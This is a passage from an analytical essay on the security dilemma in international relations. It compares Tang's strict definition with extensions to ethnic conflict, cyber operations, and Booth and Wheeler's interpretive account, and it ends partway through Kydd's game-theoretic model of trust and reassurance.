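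Tang answers that a state willing to take a province for its own sake is malign, and that its neighbour is right to arm. He can accept that a malign state may also be afraid. He would call the result a spiral, but every step in the calculation could stay the same. Glaser's best reply is that "spiral" describes the rise in tension but not its mechanism, whereas his own account shows which part of the hostility came from fear and could have been avoided. He also warns that a government that overlooks its rival's fear will read every threatening act as greed.

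That warning is useful, but one can give it without calling the situation a security dilemma in the strict sense. Glaser himself says that neither Russia's war in Ukraine nor US-China military competition in East Asia is a pure security dilemma.

### Whether a security motive is enough

All these extensions rely to some degree on treating a state that acts out of fear differently from one that acts out of ambition. Tang's distinction between motives and intentions rules this out. He argues that the usual pairs of labels, such as status quo and revisionist or security-seeking and power-seeking, mislead scholars because they sort states by their goals.

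The American political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro defends the opposite view. In *Security Seeking under Anarchy*, Taliaferro (2000) argues that the international system gives states reasons to expand only under certain conditions, and lists ten cases in which he thinks the search for security drove expansion. He argues that leaders often expand because they wrongly believe that only aggression will make their states safe. Tang examined the ten cases and accepted only one, China's entry into the Korean War.

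In October 1950, forces under American command crossed the 38th parallel and advanced towards the Yalu River, which forms most of the border between Korea and China. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel, but the American government did not take the warning seriously. Chinese soldiers crossed the Yalu later that month. China annexed no Korean territory and withdrew its last troops in 1958.

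An army was already approaching China's border, China had said what it would do, and it did not keep the territory it fought over, so this may not have been expansion at all. If it was not, Tang can accept the case and still say that no genuine expansion is benign. China's motives are also less clear than this summary suggests. The historian Chen Jian has argued that Mao wanted to drive the Americans out of the whole peninsula and to strengthen the revolution at home, which would mean that even the one surviving case was partly motivated by ambition.

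Japan before the Second World War is a harder example for both sides. It had little oil and not enough iron for a modern war, and Jervis explained its drive into China and Southeast Asia partly by the need to secure supplies. If an authority above states could have guaranteed access to raw materials, this reason for conquest would have disappeared. Without such an authority, Jervis argued, even a state that preferred the status quo might decide to expand.

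This is probably the strongest argument for considering motives, because it identifies something that could have been changed. A reliable supply of oil might satisfy a conqueror who acts out of fear, but not one who wants glory. If we diagnose security dilemmas to find out whether reassurance could work, it seems odd to ignore the motive that would decide this.

The order of events weakens the argument in Japan's case. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and began a full-scale war against China in 1937, while buying most of its oil from the United States. The United States cut off the oil in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan then went to war to take the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Its earlier expansion had therefore caused the shortage that seemed to make the last stage necessary, much as Louis XIV's conquests caused the coalition against him.

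Snyder's later book *Myths of Empire* raises doubts about the fear itself. He argues that statesmen have repeatedly exaggerated the benefits of expansion and underrated defence and retrenchment, and that these views were most extreme in Germany and Japan. By acting on them, leaders created situations in which war seemed unavoidable even to states that mainly wanted security. If that is right, a government may sincerely believe that it needs an empire because its own officials have spent years saying so. Archival evidence of sincere fear would then show what the government believed, but little about whether it had been forced to expand.

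If the Chinese government in 1937 had received a complete and accurate account of Japanese motives, it would have learned that Japan was worried about raw materials and meant to take them from China. Two frightened but benign states would be relieved to learn the truth about each other, but this account would have given China no reason to disarm.

A defender of the motive test can still say that Tang's alternative is unfair to badly placed states. A country with its own oil and an ocean around it can easily adopt a strategy that threatens nobody. If Japan could not, then calling it malign partly describes its geography. Japan's history after 1945 supports both sides. Japan became rich without an empire by buying its raw materials abroad, which suggests that conquest was never necessary. But it did so under the protection of the American navy, which is close to the guarantee Jervis said was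 missing in the 1930s.

On balance, Tang has the better argument about the definition, because almost any conqueror can describe a conquest as a matter of security. Glaser notes that Chinese officials regard the possible use of force against Taiwan as a matter of security and territorial integrity, and they may well be sincere. If sincerity were enough to make a conflict a security dilemma, the concept would cover a large share of the wars in history. However, Tang's distinction leaves the policy question mostly open, because two equally malign states may respond differently to an offer of reassurance, depending on why they are malign.

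### Ethnic groups after a state collapses

Scholars have also extended the security dilemma beyond military competition between states. Glaser mentions Glenn Snyder's work on alliances and William Wohlforth's on status. An alliance can unsettle a rival in the same way as a weapon that serves both attack and defence, and a state's anxiety about whether a peer recognises its rank can cause needless competition. Both extensions keep states as the actors, but Barry Posen's 1993 article *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict* applied the concept to ethnic groups.

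Posen wanted to explain why some groups in the former communist countries were fighting while others were not. Serbs, Croats and Bosnian Muslims were at war, but Russians and Ukrainians were, at the time, getting along relatively well. He argued that age-old hatreds could not explain this difference because they were supposed to exist everywhere. He proposed that when an empire collapses, the groups inside it suddenly become responsible for their own protection. In his argument, this "emerging anarchy" takes the place of the anarchy between states.

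Newly independent groups tend to have simple weapons, so their strength depends heavily on how many people will fight and how committed they are. This makes a group's solidarity a kind of military power that substitutes for arms. It helps the group defend itself, but it could also support an infantry attack on a neighbour. The neighbour can't tell whether the group's sense of identity is defensive or offensive any more easily than it could with tanks.

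Each group judges the danger by how the other behaved the last time nobody restrained it. Posen expected this history to look alarming because the old regimes had suppressed or distorted the record of past rivalries, families had passed on their own versions, and politicians were now retelling these in speeches to win support. Each group then strengthens its solidarity with more nationalist history and more frightening news reports. Its neighbour hears this and does the same, so the groups arm "militarily and ideologically" against each other.

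Geography can make attacking seem like the only way to defend a group. Suppose members of group A live in a town surrounded by group B, which has few weapons but is acquiring more. A's army could reach the town this year but perhaps not in three years. If A's leaders think the town will eventually be besieged, they have a reason to attack now. Posen also pointed out that small armed bands can drive out civilians with machine guns and mortars, and that raids on a single arms depot can shift the balance when weapons are scarce. He added that United Nations ceasefires tend to protect the gains of whoever is winning, which rewards an early offensive.

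Posen's theory explains well how frightened groups could come to fight, and it can explain why the danger varies from place to place. Whether it describes a security dilemma in Tang's sense depends on the stage of the conflict. Tang's three conditions could all hold while A and B are only organising and watching each other. Once A decides to attack before the window closes, it has adopted an offensive strategy, and on Tang's continuum the dilemma is over. Tang would therefore not call preventive attacks part of a security dilemma, although explaining them is the most distinctive part of Posen's theory.

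A related problem is that aggression sometimes comes before the anarchy, which makes it hard to blame the anarchy for the aggression. Tang accepts that a collapsed state can count as anarchic, but states do not always collapse first and leave frightened groups behind. In Somalia, the conduct of Siad Barre's regime did much to bring the state down. In Yugoslavia, some of the leaders who later claimed to be protecting their people had helped to break up the country.

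Other specialists were also unhappy with Posen's version. Stephen Saideman, who had been working on the same idea as a graduate student, wrote in Duck of Minerva's *Ethnic Security Dilemma Regrets* (2015) that he had been frustrated ever since Posen published first. In Saideman's work, groups compete for control of the state because whichever group holds it can threaten the rest. On that view, control of a functioning government may be the most dangerous means of threatening other groups, and the dilemma can arise without the state collapsing. Saideman's account covers more cases than Posen's but makes the first of Tang's conditions harder to satisfy.

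Stuart Kaufman argues that people do not take part in ethnic violence unless they actively want to harm one another. Tang replies that wanting to harm someone is a malign intention, so Kaufman has described a conflict in which the security dilemma cannot operate. Kaufman could say that the hatred developed later, out of fear. The dilemma could then explain how the hostility began, though it still would not describe the war.

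### Roe's tight, regular and loose dilemmas

Roe shared many of Tang's doubts about this literature. In *Former Yugoslavia*, he criticised Posen, Kaufman and Erik Melander, and argued that the concept explains most when scholars follow Butterfield and reserve it for conflicts between parties that mean each other no harm. He reasoned that the dilemma causes the conflict when the parties are benign, but explains only how an existing conflict became worse when they are malign.

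Roe's best example is the violence between Romanians and Hungarians in the Transylvanian city of Tirgu Mures in March 1990. After the communist regime fell, Hungarians there wanted more schooling in their own language. Many Romanians saw this as a threat to their position, and perhaps as a first step towards separation. On the second day of clashes, a thin police line separated about 5,000 Hungarians from 2,000 Romanians in the main square. Roe cites estimates of six dead and between 250 and 300 seriously injured.

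Neither group had an army, so Roe based the dilemma on societal security, meaning a community's ability to preserve its identity. He borrowed the idea from a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School. In a societal security dilemma, schools, language laws and symbols take the place of arms, and one group's effort to protect its culture looks to the other like an attack on its own culture. A weak state takes the place of anarchy. Romania still had a government in March 1990, but Roe argues that it could not give the two communities reliable ways to make their intentions clear.

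Roe knew that intentions are difficult to establish, although he thought scholars could at least reach a probable judgement. So he shifted attention to each side's security requirements, or what it believes it needs in order to be safe, and in 2001 he used these to distinguish three kinds of dilemma:

- In a *tight* dilemma, the two sides' requirements are compatible but they believe otherwise. Tirgu Mures fits this description, if Hungarian schools and Romanian identity could in fact have coexisted.
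- In a *regular* dilemma, both sides seek security but their requirements really do conflict. Collins's state that needs insecure neighbours belongs here.
- In a *loose* dilemma, one or both sides may want power for other reasons, and the dynamics of fear and reaction merely make the conflict worse.

The scheme lets scholars use the term broadly while specifying how strictly they mean it. The advice also differs by case, since better information could end a tight dilemma but would only clarify a regular one. Tang objects that by this point Roe's definition no longer required the absence of malign intentions. Compatible requirements are a poor replacement for that condition, because two benign groups can have a real conflict of interest, as the states sharing a river did, and a malign group can attack a neighbour whose needs are compatible with its own.

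Roe applied his categories to the conflict between the Croatian government and the country's Serb minority. Tang answers that Franjo Tudjman, Croatia's president, was an aggressor, and that Slobodan Milosevic of Serbia possibly was too. Tang allows that Milosevic's rhetoric and behaviour may have turned Tudjman into an aggressor, but says that Tudjman would still have been one. Roe could accept all of this and still place the conflict in his loose category. Tang would then ask why it should be called a security dilemma at all, and Roe's own earlier argument about Butterfield makes that hard to answer.

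In his 2011 article on ethnic conflict, Tang proposes combining the security dilemma with the broader spiral model, so that a single account can follow a conflict from mutual fear to deliberate aggression. It could cover conflicts in which leaders stir up their followers as well as cases such as Azerbaijan and Georgia, where he thinks the pressure came from below. This seems more promising than using one term for the whole process, because it allows fear and ambition to dominate at different times.

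The choice of diagnosis affects policy recommendations. Chaim Kaufmann (not Stuart Kaufman) relied on Posen's argument to recommend partition, the physical separation of warring groups. If intermingled populations drive the fear, separating them should reduce it. Tang notes that even a peaceful separation requires measures to contain the security dilemma, because the two groups will still be neighbours and will now have armies.

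### Breaking into networks for defence

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the American scholar Ben Buchanan returned to states as the actors and applied the security dilemma to their cyber operations. He argues that a serious operation can take months to prepare, because an attacker has to find a way into the target's network, learn how it is arranged and often write software for that particular system. A government that waits for a crisis before it starts will have nothing ready, so governments have a reason to break into their rivals' networks in peacetime.

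Governments also break into foreign networks to protect their own. Buchanan discusses an American operation against a group of Chinese hackers that the National Security Agency code-named Byzantine Candor. The agency got into computers the hackers were using and learned about their methods and targets, which helped it defend American systems. To China, though, the operation would have looked like a foreign intelligence service inside its military computers.

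A state that finds an intruder in its network has trouble telling what the intruder wants, because the early steps of spying and of preparing an attack are largely the same. Even an intruder who came only to gather information could later use the same access to cause damage. The cautious response is to assume the worst and break into the other side's networks in return.

Anarchy applies unchanged in cyber operations, because the actors are still states and no authority can inspect their networks or enforce rules between them. Access to a rival's networks, along with the software and knowledge needed to use it, takes the place of arms. This access makes reassurance harder than a fleet does. It is secret, so a rival reacts only when it discovers the intrusion, and may then learn of several years' activity at once. A state also cannot show how limited its access is without revealing it, and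 the rival would then immediately shut it out.

A state also has to gain access inside someone else's systems. In the earlier example of the mountain pass, a benign state fortified its own end, whereas a state that hacks for defence is, in a sense, posting a lookout at the other end. Whether Tang would count this as a deliberate threat probably depends on what the intruder leaves behind. A state can read the plans of hostile hackers without meaning to threaten anyone. Hiding software that could switch off a rival's power grid in a war looks much more like taking a hostage, even if the government hopes never to use the software. Buchanan's argument works for both kinds of intrusion because the victim cannot easily tell them apart, but only the first would clearly pass Tang's test.

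Some evidence suggests that the danger is smaller than the logic implies. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness catalogued cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found that governments mostly showed restraint. This counts against the prediction of rapid escalation. A dilemma could still exist on Tang's definition, since he treats spirals as a possible result, and states have long tolerated a good deal of espionage from one another. But the finding does suggest that governments that discover an intruder often stop short of assuming the worst.

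### What a wider concept gains and loses

A wider concept is useful mainly for practical reasons, because governments seldom know whether a rival is benign, and many rivals are probably mixed. A government told that there is no security dilemma may conclude that it can ignore the other side's fears, which would be a mistake with a state like the one in the calculation above. In Glaser's example, the United States and the Soviet Union both deployed missiles carrying several warheads in search of greater security, and he argues that both would have been safer if neither had. That could be true even if Tang is right that one of the two was malign.

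The wider concept also draws attention to mechanisms that a study of armies would miss, and researchers can identify these without first settling the definition. Posen noticed that the way a group teaches history can threaten another group as a weapon would, and Roe that a dispute over schools can escalate much as an arms race does.

Under a wider definition, calling a conflict a security dilemma no longer identifies its cause. In a strict security dilemma, fear under anarchy is the reason two states are in conflict at all, but a looser definition also covers wars that ambition would have produced anyway, where fear may account for only a small part. Rosato widens the term furthest, holding that great powers are always under the security dilemma. If he is right, learning that two great powers are in one adds nothing to what was already known about them, and the interesting questions are how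 intensely they compete and why.

Using the term broadly can also suggest that neither side is at fault, a judgement that fits only the strict cases. Jervis described the diagnosis as a "no fault" argument, so saying that Japan faced a security dilemma in 1937 can sound like saying that China and Japan stumbled into war together. Few scholars who defend these extensions would want to say that. They could avoid it by writing, as Glaser does about Taiwan, that security dilemma dynamics intensify a conflict that has another source.

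Taiwan also shows how mislabeling a conflict as a security dilemma can suggest the wrong remedy. The usual advice for a security dilemma is to choose weapons that can defend but not attack. Glaser argues that even purely defensive weapons on Taiwan would alarm Beijing, because they would make the island harder to coerce and perhaps more willing to declare independence. The two governments disagree about Taiwan's future and about whether force is an acceptable way to decide it, and choosing defensive weapons would not resolve that disagreement.

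## Booth and Wheeler on interpretation and response

Whereas Tang and the scholars he criticises argue mostly about which kinds of state can be in a security dilemma, Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler start from what a single government can know. Their 1992 definition, which allowed for the deliberate security dilemma, already placed the uncertainty in the observer's mind. In 2008 they developed it into a "two-level strategic predicament", in which decision-makers must first judge what another state is doing and then choose how to react.

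### The two levels

The first level is the dilemma of interpretation. When a neighbour buys new weapons or moves its troops, a government has to decide whether the neighbour is protecting itself or preparing to change the status quo in its own favour. Booth and Wheeler call this a dilemma because the government believes it must choose and usually finds both answers unwelcome.

The second level is the dilemma of response. The government can signal that it will react in kind, hoping to deter the neighbour, or that it means no harm. If it confronts a neighbour that only wanted to be safe, its misplaced suspicion risks creating hostility that neither side intended. It exposes itself to coercion if it misplaces its trust and reassures a hostile neighbour.

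Governments have reason to fear misplaced trust more than misplaced suspicion, since they can survive wasted arms spending more easily than an occupation. Misplaced suspicion is also harder to notice. A government that trusts an aggressor eventually discovers its mistake, but one that arms against a harmless neighbour will see no attack and may well conclude that deterrence worked.

Booth and Wheeler say that the dilemma of response logically begins once the government has settled the dilemma of interpretation. "Settled" probably means that the government has reached a working judgement, because they add that nobody can fully settle an interpretation and that a rational government keeps revising it. If the government were certain, the response would be fairly obvious, because it would deter a hostile state and reassure a frightened one. A government that thinks its neighbour is probably harmless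 still has to decide how much to risk on that judgement, a question Kydd's model addresses by treating trust as a probability.

### Why the uncertainty cannot be resolved

Booth and Wheeler argue that governments can never be completely certain about the present and future intentions of those able to harm them. They call this "unresolvable uncertainty" and trace it to the ambiguity of weapons and the impossibility of knowing other minds.

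Defences can also aid an attack, as when a shield lets a soldier advance more safely with a sword. Booth and Wheeler's main modern example is missile defence. The George W. Bush administration said its interceptors would protect the United States from a limited attack by a country such as Iran or North Korea. Critics, including Russian and Chinese planners, feared that the United States might one day combine the interceptors with its own nuclear missiles in a disarming first strike.

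A simple example shows why both readings were reasonable. Suppose a country has 100 long-range missiles and its rival builds a defence that can stop 10. The defence would make little difference if the country launched all 100. But if the rival struck first and destroyed 90, the defence could stop the remaining 10, leaving the country unable to retaliate. The same defence could also stop an attack by a small state with only a few missiles. Inspecting the interceptors would not reveal which use the rival intended.

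The other source of uncertainty is that nobody has direct access to what another person thinks or feels, which philosophers call the other minds problem. People misread even their friends, and governments have to interpret foreign leaders who may come from a very different culture, keep most of their deliberations secret and sometimes lie. Booth and Wheeler accept that leaders can often understand one another to some extent, and even empathize. But they think national security planners need unusually high confidence, because a mistake could lead to anything from the loss of some money and prestige to defeat in war.

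Uncertainty about the future makes both problems worse. Even if Chinese leaders trusted the current American president, they could not be sure how a later one might use missile defences. China has the same difficulty in reassuring the United States about space, where civilian and military technology overlap. China could easily justify its anti-satellite weapon test in early 2007 as a reply to American plans, but the test did nothing to calm American suspicions. Booth and Wheeler quote Bruce Blair and Chen Yali, who thought China could do nothing to convince American worst-case analysts that its space technology could not possibly threaten the United States.

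Uncertainty alone does not produce a security dilemma. French nuclear weapons could destroy Berlin, and no German can be completely sure who will govern France in twenty years, but Germany does not plan its defences around a French attack. Booth and Wheeler describe uncertainty as "a house in which there are many rooms", some much safer than others. They also say the concept applies only where someone's intentions are involved, so it is of little use for understanding the danger of a pandemic.

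### The security paradox and the strategic challenge

Booth and Wheeler define a security paradox as a situation in which two or more actors, each seeking only to improve its own security, increase the tension between them and leave everyone less secure. People often confuse this with a security dilemma, which is a choice that can lead to a paradox if made badly. A government that correctly guesses that its neighbour is harmless, and successfully reassures it, has faced a dilemma without ending up in a paradox.

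Booth and Wheeler's definition of the paradox requires that the actors seek only security, but their definition of the dilemma does not. So they keep something like Tang's condition that neither side has malign intentions, but they apply it to the outcome, the paradox.

The dilemma also ends if leaders conclude that the other state is a definite threat. Booth and Wheeler call this situation a strategic challenge. It may still be very difficult, since the government has to decide which weapons to buy and whether to fight now or later, but it no longer has to wonder whether the other side is merely frightened.

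This is a little hard to reconcile with unresolvable uncertainty, because if nobody can be certain about another state's intentions, it is not clear how anyone could establish that a threat is definite. "Definite" seems to describe what the leaders believe. Booth and Wheeler acknowledge that the belief may be wrong and that acting on it can create a security paradox. A government can therefore do the most damage after it has stopped feeling any dilemma. At the extreme, a government that assumes the worst about everyone has no security dilemmas, because it has already decided how to interpret what others do.

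The table compares this account with Tang's for two armed states under anarchy.

| Situation | A dilemma for Tang? | A dilemma for Booth and Wheeler? |
|---|---|---|
| Both are benign and unsure of each other | Yes | Yes |
| Both are benign, but one is convinced that the other is a threat | Yes, until one adopts an aggressive strategy | Not for the convinced state |
| One is malign and the other is unsure | No | Yes, for the unsure state |
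| One is malign and the other is convinced of it | No | Not for the convinced state |

The two accounts often agree, which is probably why people use them interchangeably. They differ when a government misjudges the other side's intentions or has not yet decided what those intentions are. Booth and Wheeler's example of an undecided government is Britain in the mid-1930s.

### Britain and German rearmament

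In March 1935, two years after Hitler took power, Germany announced that it had an air force and would bring back conscription, although the Treaty of Versailles prohibited both. Booth and Wheeler describe the British government as unsure what the new regime wanted. Confronting Germany might provoke a nationalism that the humiliation of Versailles had already inflamed. Accepting Germany's new military status might reassure Berlin about its place in Europe, but it would give Germany a head start in any arms race that followed.

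Either interpretation was possible at the time. Germany's neighbours were armed, many people in Britain thought the treaty unfair, and a less ambitious German government might also have wanted to rearm. Historians have since disagreed about how unusual Hitler's aims were. In 1961 the British historian A. J. P. Taylor likened Hitler's foreign policy to that of earlier German leaders. Ferguson (2006), in *The Pity of Peace*, considers this comparison a profound error. Booth and Wheeler argue that scholars should have some sympathy for ministers who had little time or information, since historians with plenty of both cannot agree.

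In June 1935 Britain tried to reassure Germany by agreeing that it could build a fleet 35 per cent as large as Britain's. The New Republic's *Britain Veers Toward Germany* reported that Germany could have at least 45 per cent as many submarines as Britain, and possibly an equal number. The magazine remarked, apparently with some irony, that Germany now had a stake in British sea power, since every 100 tons Britain added would entitle Germany to another 35. The agreement prevented a naval race if Germany only wanted equality and respect, but if it wanted conquest, Britain had approved a much larger fleet for it than Versailles allowed. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

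British leaders seem to have relied more on their impressions of Hitler than on counts of his weapons. In *British Decision Makers’ Perceptions of Nazi Germany’s Intentions*, Keren Yarhi-Milo found strong evidence that they paid selective attention to information they found vivid and personally credible, but only weak evidence that they inferred German intentions from military capabilities or doctrine. This suggests that the other minds problem mattered more in this case than the ambiguity of weapons. Selective attention also helps explain how ministers who read the same reports could come to different conclusions.

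Some scholars doubt that the British government was uncertain. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect appeasement to prevent a war. On this account, the leaders believed by 1936 that the balance of power had shifted towards Germany, and wanted to delay the fighting until British rearmament could reverse the shift. If that is right, Britain faced a strategic challenge by then, and appeasement was a way of preparing for war, even though it looked like reassurance.

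Others find this hard to believe, at least about the Munich Agreement of 1938. A writer on appeasement interviewed in LibMod's *I fear another Munich Agreement is in the making* calls the idea that Chamberlain was buying time historically untenable, and stresses how little information people had and how much they disagreed. According to History News Network, Chamberlain also persuaded Hitler to sign a declaration that their countries would never go to war with each other, and saw it as the first step towards lasting trust. He would not have needed to believe that if he had only been playing for time. The two sides may be describing different people or different years, and Chamberlain's hopes in 1938 do not show what the whole government thought in 1935.

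Booth and Wheeler's definition is harder to apply than it first appears. A historian using it needs to know what British ministers believed, which can be just as difficult as finding out what Hitler intended, as Tang's definition requires. The ministers themselves would have found Booth and Wheeler's definition easier to apply than Tang's, because they could usually tell whether they were unsure of Hitler's intentions but could hardly know what those intentions were.

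Tang treats Hitler's Germany as malign, so by his definition Britain and Germany were not in a security dilemma in the mid-1930s, whatever the British believed.

### Does uncertainty make a security dilemma?

In the notes to *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, Tang says that Booth and Wheeler's account suffers from "serious misunderstandings". The main objection that follows from his definition is that uncertainty about another state's intentions does not make either side benign. In 1935, for example, Britain was unsure of Germany's intentions, but Germany would have been just as dangerous if every British minister had trusted Hitler.

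Tang could add that Booth and Wheeler use one name for two opposite situations. Learning the other side's true intentions would reassure two benign states, but it would have given Britain a reason to arm faster. Knowing that a situation is a security dilemma in their sense is therefore not enough to choose the right response.

The best reply is that decision-makers have to act before they know the other side's intentions. Booth and Wheeler emphasise that they do so with limited information, often under great time pressure, and with terrible risks if they are wrong. Similarly, the doctor has to decide whether to operate without being able to test the lump, and the decision is hard because the two possible conditions call for opposite treatments. A definition that depends on what the other side's intentions turn out to be leaves out the problem of having to decide without knowing them.

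This reply is convincing as a defence of studying the choice, but less so as an explanation of conflict. The hard choice Britain faced in 1935 helps explain why it rearmed slowly and signed the naval agreement, but it explains almost nothing about why Germany invaded Poland in 1939, which we can't understand without knowing what Hitler wanted.

Mitchell thinks disputes over definition have helped obscure the key insight of security dilemma theory. That is a fair complaint about some of them, but here the definition changes what it means to say that Britain faced a security dilemma over Germany in the 1930s. In Booth and Wheeler's terms, Britain could face one without the two countries being in a security paradox, so using the term their way does not imply that the war was a tragic misunderstanding.

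### Three logics and security dilemma sensibility

When leaders lack time and information, they tend to fall back on their general beliefs about how the world works. Booth and Wheeler group these beliefs into three "logics":

- *Fatalist* logic holds that states can never escape security competition, so each should mistrust the others and take what advantage it prudently can. The closest modern theory is the offensive realism of the American political scientist John Mearsheimer.
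- *Mitigator* logic holds that states can dampen the competition for a time but not end it. They might do this through international law, careful diplomacy or security regimes, which are rules that each state follows because it expects the others to do the same.
- *Transcender* logic holds that people made the present order and could make a very different one. Booth and Wheeler's most hopeful example is the security community in Western Europe, whose members have stopped preparing for war against one another.

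Booth and Wheeler think the most promising ideas lie between mitigator and transcender logic, and they warn that fatalism about insecurity tends to be self-fulfilling. If two states always assume the worst of each other, neither will learn that the other would have cooperated.

Booth and Wheeler's main practical proposal is that leaders should develop "security dilemma sensibility", meaning the intention and ability to perceive the motives behind another state's military behaviour, to recognise that those motives may be complicated, and to respond accordingly. Leaders should ask whether the other side is acting out of fear, and whether their own actions have helped to cause that fear. The second question is probably harder, because governments often assume that their peaceful purposes are obvious. Butterfield thought that no one could really feel the other side's fear.

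Gorbachev is Booth and Wheeler's chief counterexample. They argue that he came to understand how threatening Soviet forces looked to the West, and so offered to remove those that caused the most alarm. A less sensitive leader might have seen Western fears as propaganda or as leverage.

A leader can have sensibility without trusting a rival. The leader might consider whether the rival is frightened and conclude, after looking carefully, that it isn't. Or the leader might decide that the rival is frightened but still dangerous, like the states Glaser classifies as both greedy and insecure.

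Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2009) praised the two-level definition in Booth and Wheeler's book as sophisticated, and the idea of sensibility for drawing attention to human agency. Other writers have since recommended sensibility as a policy. APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China* argues that the national security bureaucracies in Washington and Beijing encourage mistrust and hawkish policies, and that sensibility is the only near-term fix. But if the bureaucracies are the problem, sensibility in one leader may not be enough.

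A more general criticism is that sensibility describes an attitude without saying when to act on it. *Aikido and world politics* criticizes debates about the security dilemma for drawing mainly on European and North American experience, and for seldom explaining how to deal with the risk of attack without bringing about the outcome one wants to avoid. Booth and Wheeler's advice would have helped a British minister in 1935 ask better questions about Germany, but not decide how many aircraft to order before he had the answers.

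### Wheeler's later work on trust

In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Wheeler tried to explain how leaders might get reliable answers. According to a review by van de Wetering (2018), Wheeler had earlier suggested that a leader could begin to build trust with a dramatic gesture, a "leap in the dark". In the book, he argued that such gestures are easy to misread, and that enemies interpret each other's signals accurately only after their leaders have formed a personal bond.

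In Wheeler's account, trust-building starts with two leaders who have security dilemma sensibility. They meet in person and form an impression of each other's trustworthiness from what they say and how they behave. If they also come to see each other as human beings and identify with each other's interests, they may eventually stop calculating the risk of betrayal. Wheeler calls this bonded trust and distinguishes it from calculative trust, which rests on an estimate of that risk.

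Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) discussed Wheeler's book with him in *Roundtable XI-4*. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein thought his conditions were so demanding that the theory might apply to very little. Of his three main cases, only the meetings between American and Soviet leaders at the end of the Cold War produced both trust and an agreement. Barack Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, never met. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, formed a bond at a private lunch in September 1998, their third encounter. But Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, did not share that bond and wrecked their peace process by attacking India at Kargil.

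Stein also argued that leaders can read each other correctly without any bond. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, flew to Israel in November 1977 and convinced most senior Israeli leaders that he wanted peace, although he and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely. Wheeler replied that Begin himself did not take the visit as proof of peaceful intent, and that the eventual treaty needed American mediation. Both may be right about the facts, since Stein was describing most of the leadership and Wheeler only Begin. But the treaty has lasted for decades, so former enemies seem able to keep the peace without a bond if they have calculation, hard bargaining and a mediator.

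Wheeler has since worked with Marcus Holmes on why some leaders have more sensibility than others. They treat sensibility as a matter of degree and suggest that it depends partly on how readily a person trusts outsiders, how much they care about others' impressions and how much they rely on intuition. Sensibility is hard to observe. After meeting Kim Jong-un in June 2018, Donald Trump suspended military exercises with South Korea, calling them "very provocative". Wheeler cites this as a plausible example of sensibility, but Trump also said that the suspension would save a great deal of money. Wheeler and Holmes also raise the possibility of "fake bonding", in which a leader pretends to feel a personal connection to win concessions.

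In his reply to Jervis and colleagues, Wheeler says that sensibility can be critical when both sides would return cooperation rather than exploit it, but that it is misguided and potentially dangerous when the other leader has malign intent. He recommends that leaders meet in person to test which is the case, but warns that the intuition they form may be wrong. Tang builds this question of intent into his definition. A government can be in Booth and Wheeler's dilemma without knowing whether its rival is benign, but whether their remedy works depends largely on the answer.

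For this reason, Van de Wetering thinks Wheeler should have examined Chamberlain more closely. Chamberlain flew to Germany three times in September 1938 to talk to Hitler in person. After the first visit, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who could be relied upon to keep his word.

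## Andrew Kydd's account of trust

The American political scientist Andrew Kydd used game theory to study how sure a government should be about a rival before it risks cooperating, a question Booth and Wheeler leave open. His fullest treatment is the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He defines trust as the probability that one side assigns to the other being a security seeker, which in his model means a state that would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Kydd argues that states can stay at peace if they trust each other enough, but that states with too little trust may even start preventive wars, attacking now because they fear being attacked later.

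In the model, each state knows its own type but not the other's. A security seeker has the preferences of the stag hunt, and a hostile state has those of the prisoner's dilemma, so a hostile state always defects in a single round. A security seeker's best choice depends on the other state's type, which it has to guess.

### How much trust is enough

Suppose a security seeker has trust t and faces the payoffs in the stag hunt table. If other security seekers cooperate and hostile states defect, cooperating brings 2 with probability t and −1 with probability 1 − t, for an average of 3t − 1. Defecting brings 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, for an average of t. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3t − 1 ≥ t, which means when trust is at least one half.

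If a state's trust is 0.6, for instance, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting is worth 0.6. If its trust is 0.4, cooperating is worth only 0.2 and defecting is worth 0.4, so the state will arm even if it sincerely wants peace.

The threshold is one half only because of the numbers in this example. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive a general version, which amounts to the loss from being exploited divided by the sum of that loss and what a security seeker gains by returning cooperation instead of exploiting it. Here both amounts are 1. If the loss from being exploited were 3, the threshold would rise to three quarters. This fits Jervis's comparison of Britain and Austria, since Austria had more to lose from a wrong guess and so needed more trust.

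Trust also has to be mutual. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B is a security seeker, but B thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that A is one. B will arm whether or not it is a security seeker. If A knows how little B trusts it, A will expect B to arm and will arm too, even though it has little doubt about B's aims.

Two states that trust each other enough to cooperate might still both arm, because mutual arming is also a stable outcome of the stag hunt. Kydd sets this outcome aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other and would both gain from cooperating.

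### Reassurance over two rounds

Two security seekers whose trust is below one half will both arm if they play only one round. Kydd's reassurance game gives them a chance to avoid this by adding an earlier round. Both states choose at the same time, see what the other did, revise their trust and choose again. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a number, *a*, which measures how much is at stake in the first round relative to the second. Two rivals might, for example, decide whether to pull some troops back from a border before they decide whether to cut their armies. If the first decision matters half as much as the second, *a* is 0.5.

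The first round is most useful if security seekers cooperate in it and hostile states do not, because each side then learns the other's type. Cooperation is then a costly signal, an act that shows benign intentions because a hostile state would lose too much by copying it. In the second round, two security seekers that have both cooperated do so again, and everyone else defects. This works only if neither type can do better by behaving like the other.

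A security seeker that cooperates in the first round gets a(3t − 1) from it on average. With probability t the other side is also a security seeker, and the two go on to earn 2 each in the second round. If it defects instead, it gets at in the first round and nothing in the second, because the other side now takes it for a hostile state. Cooperating is at least as good when

a(3t − 1) + 2t ≥ at, which means a ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

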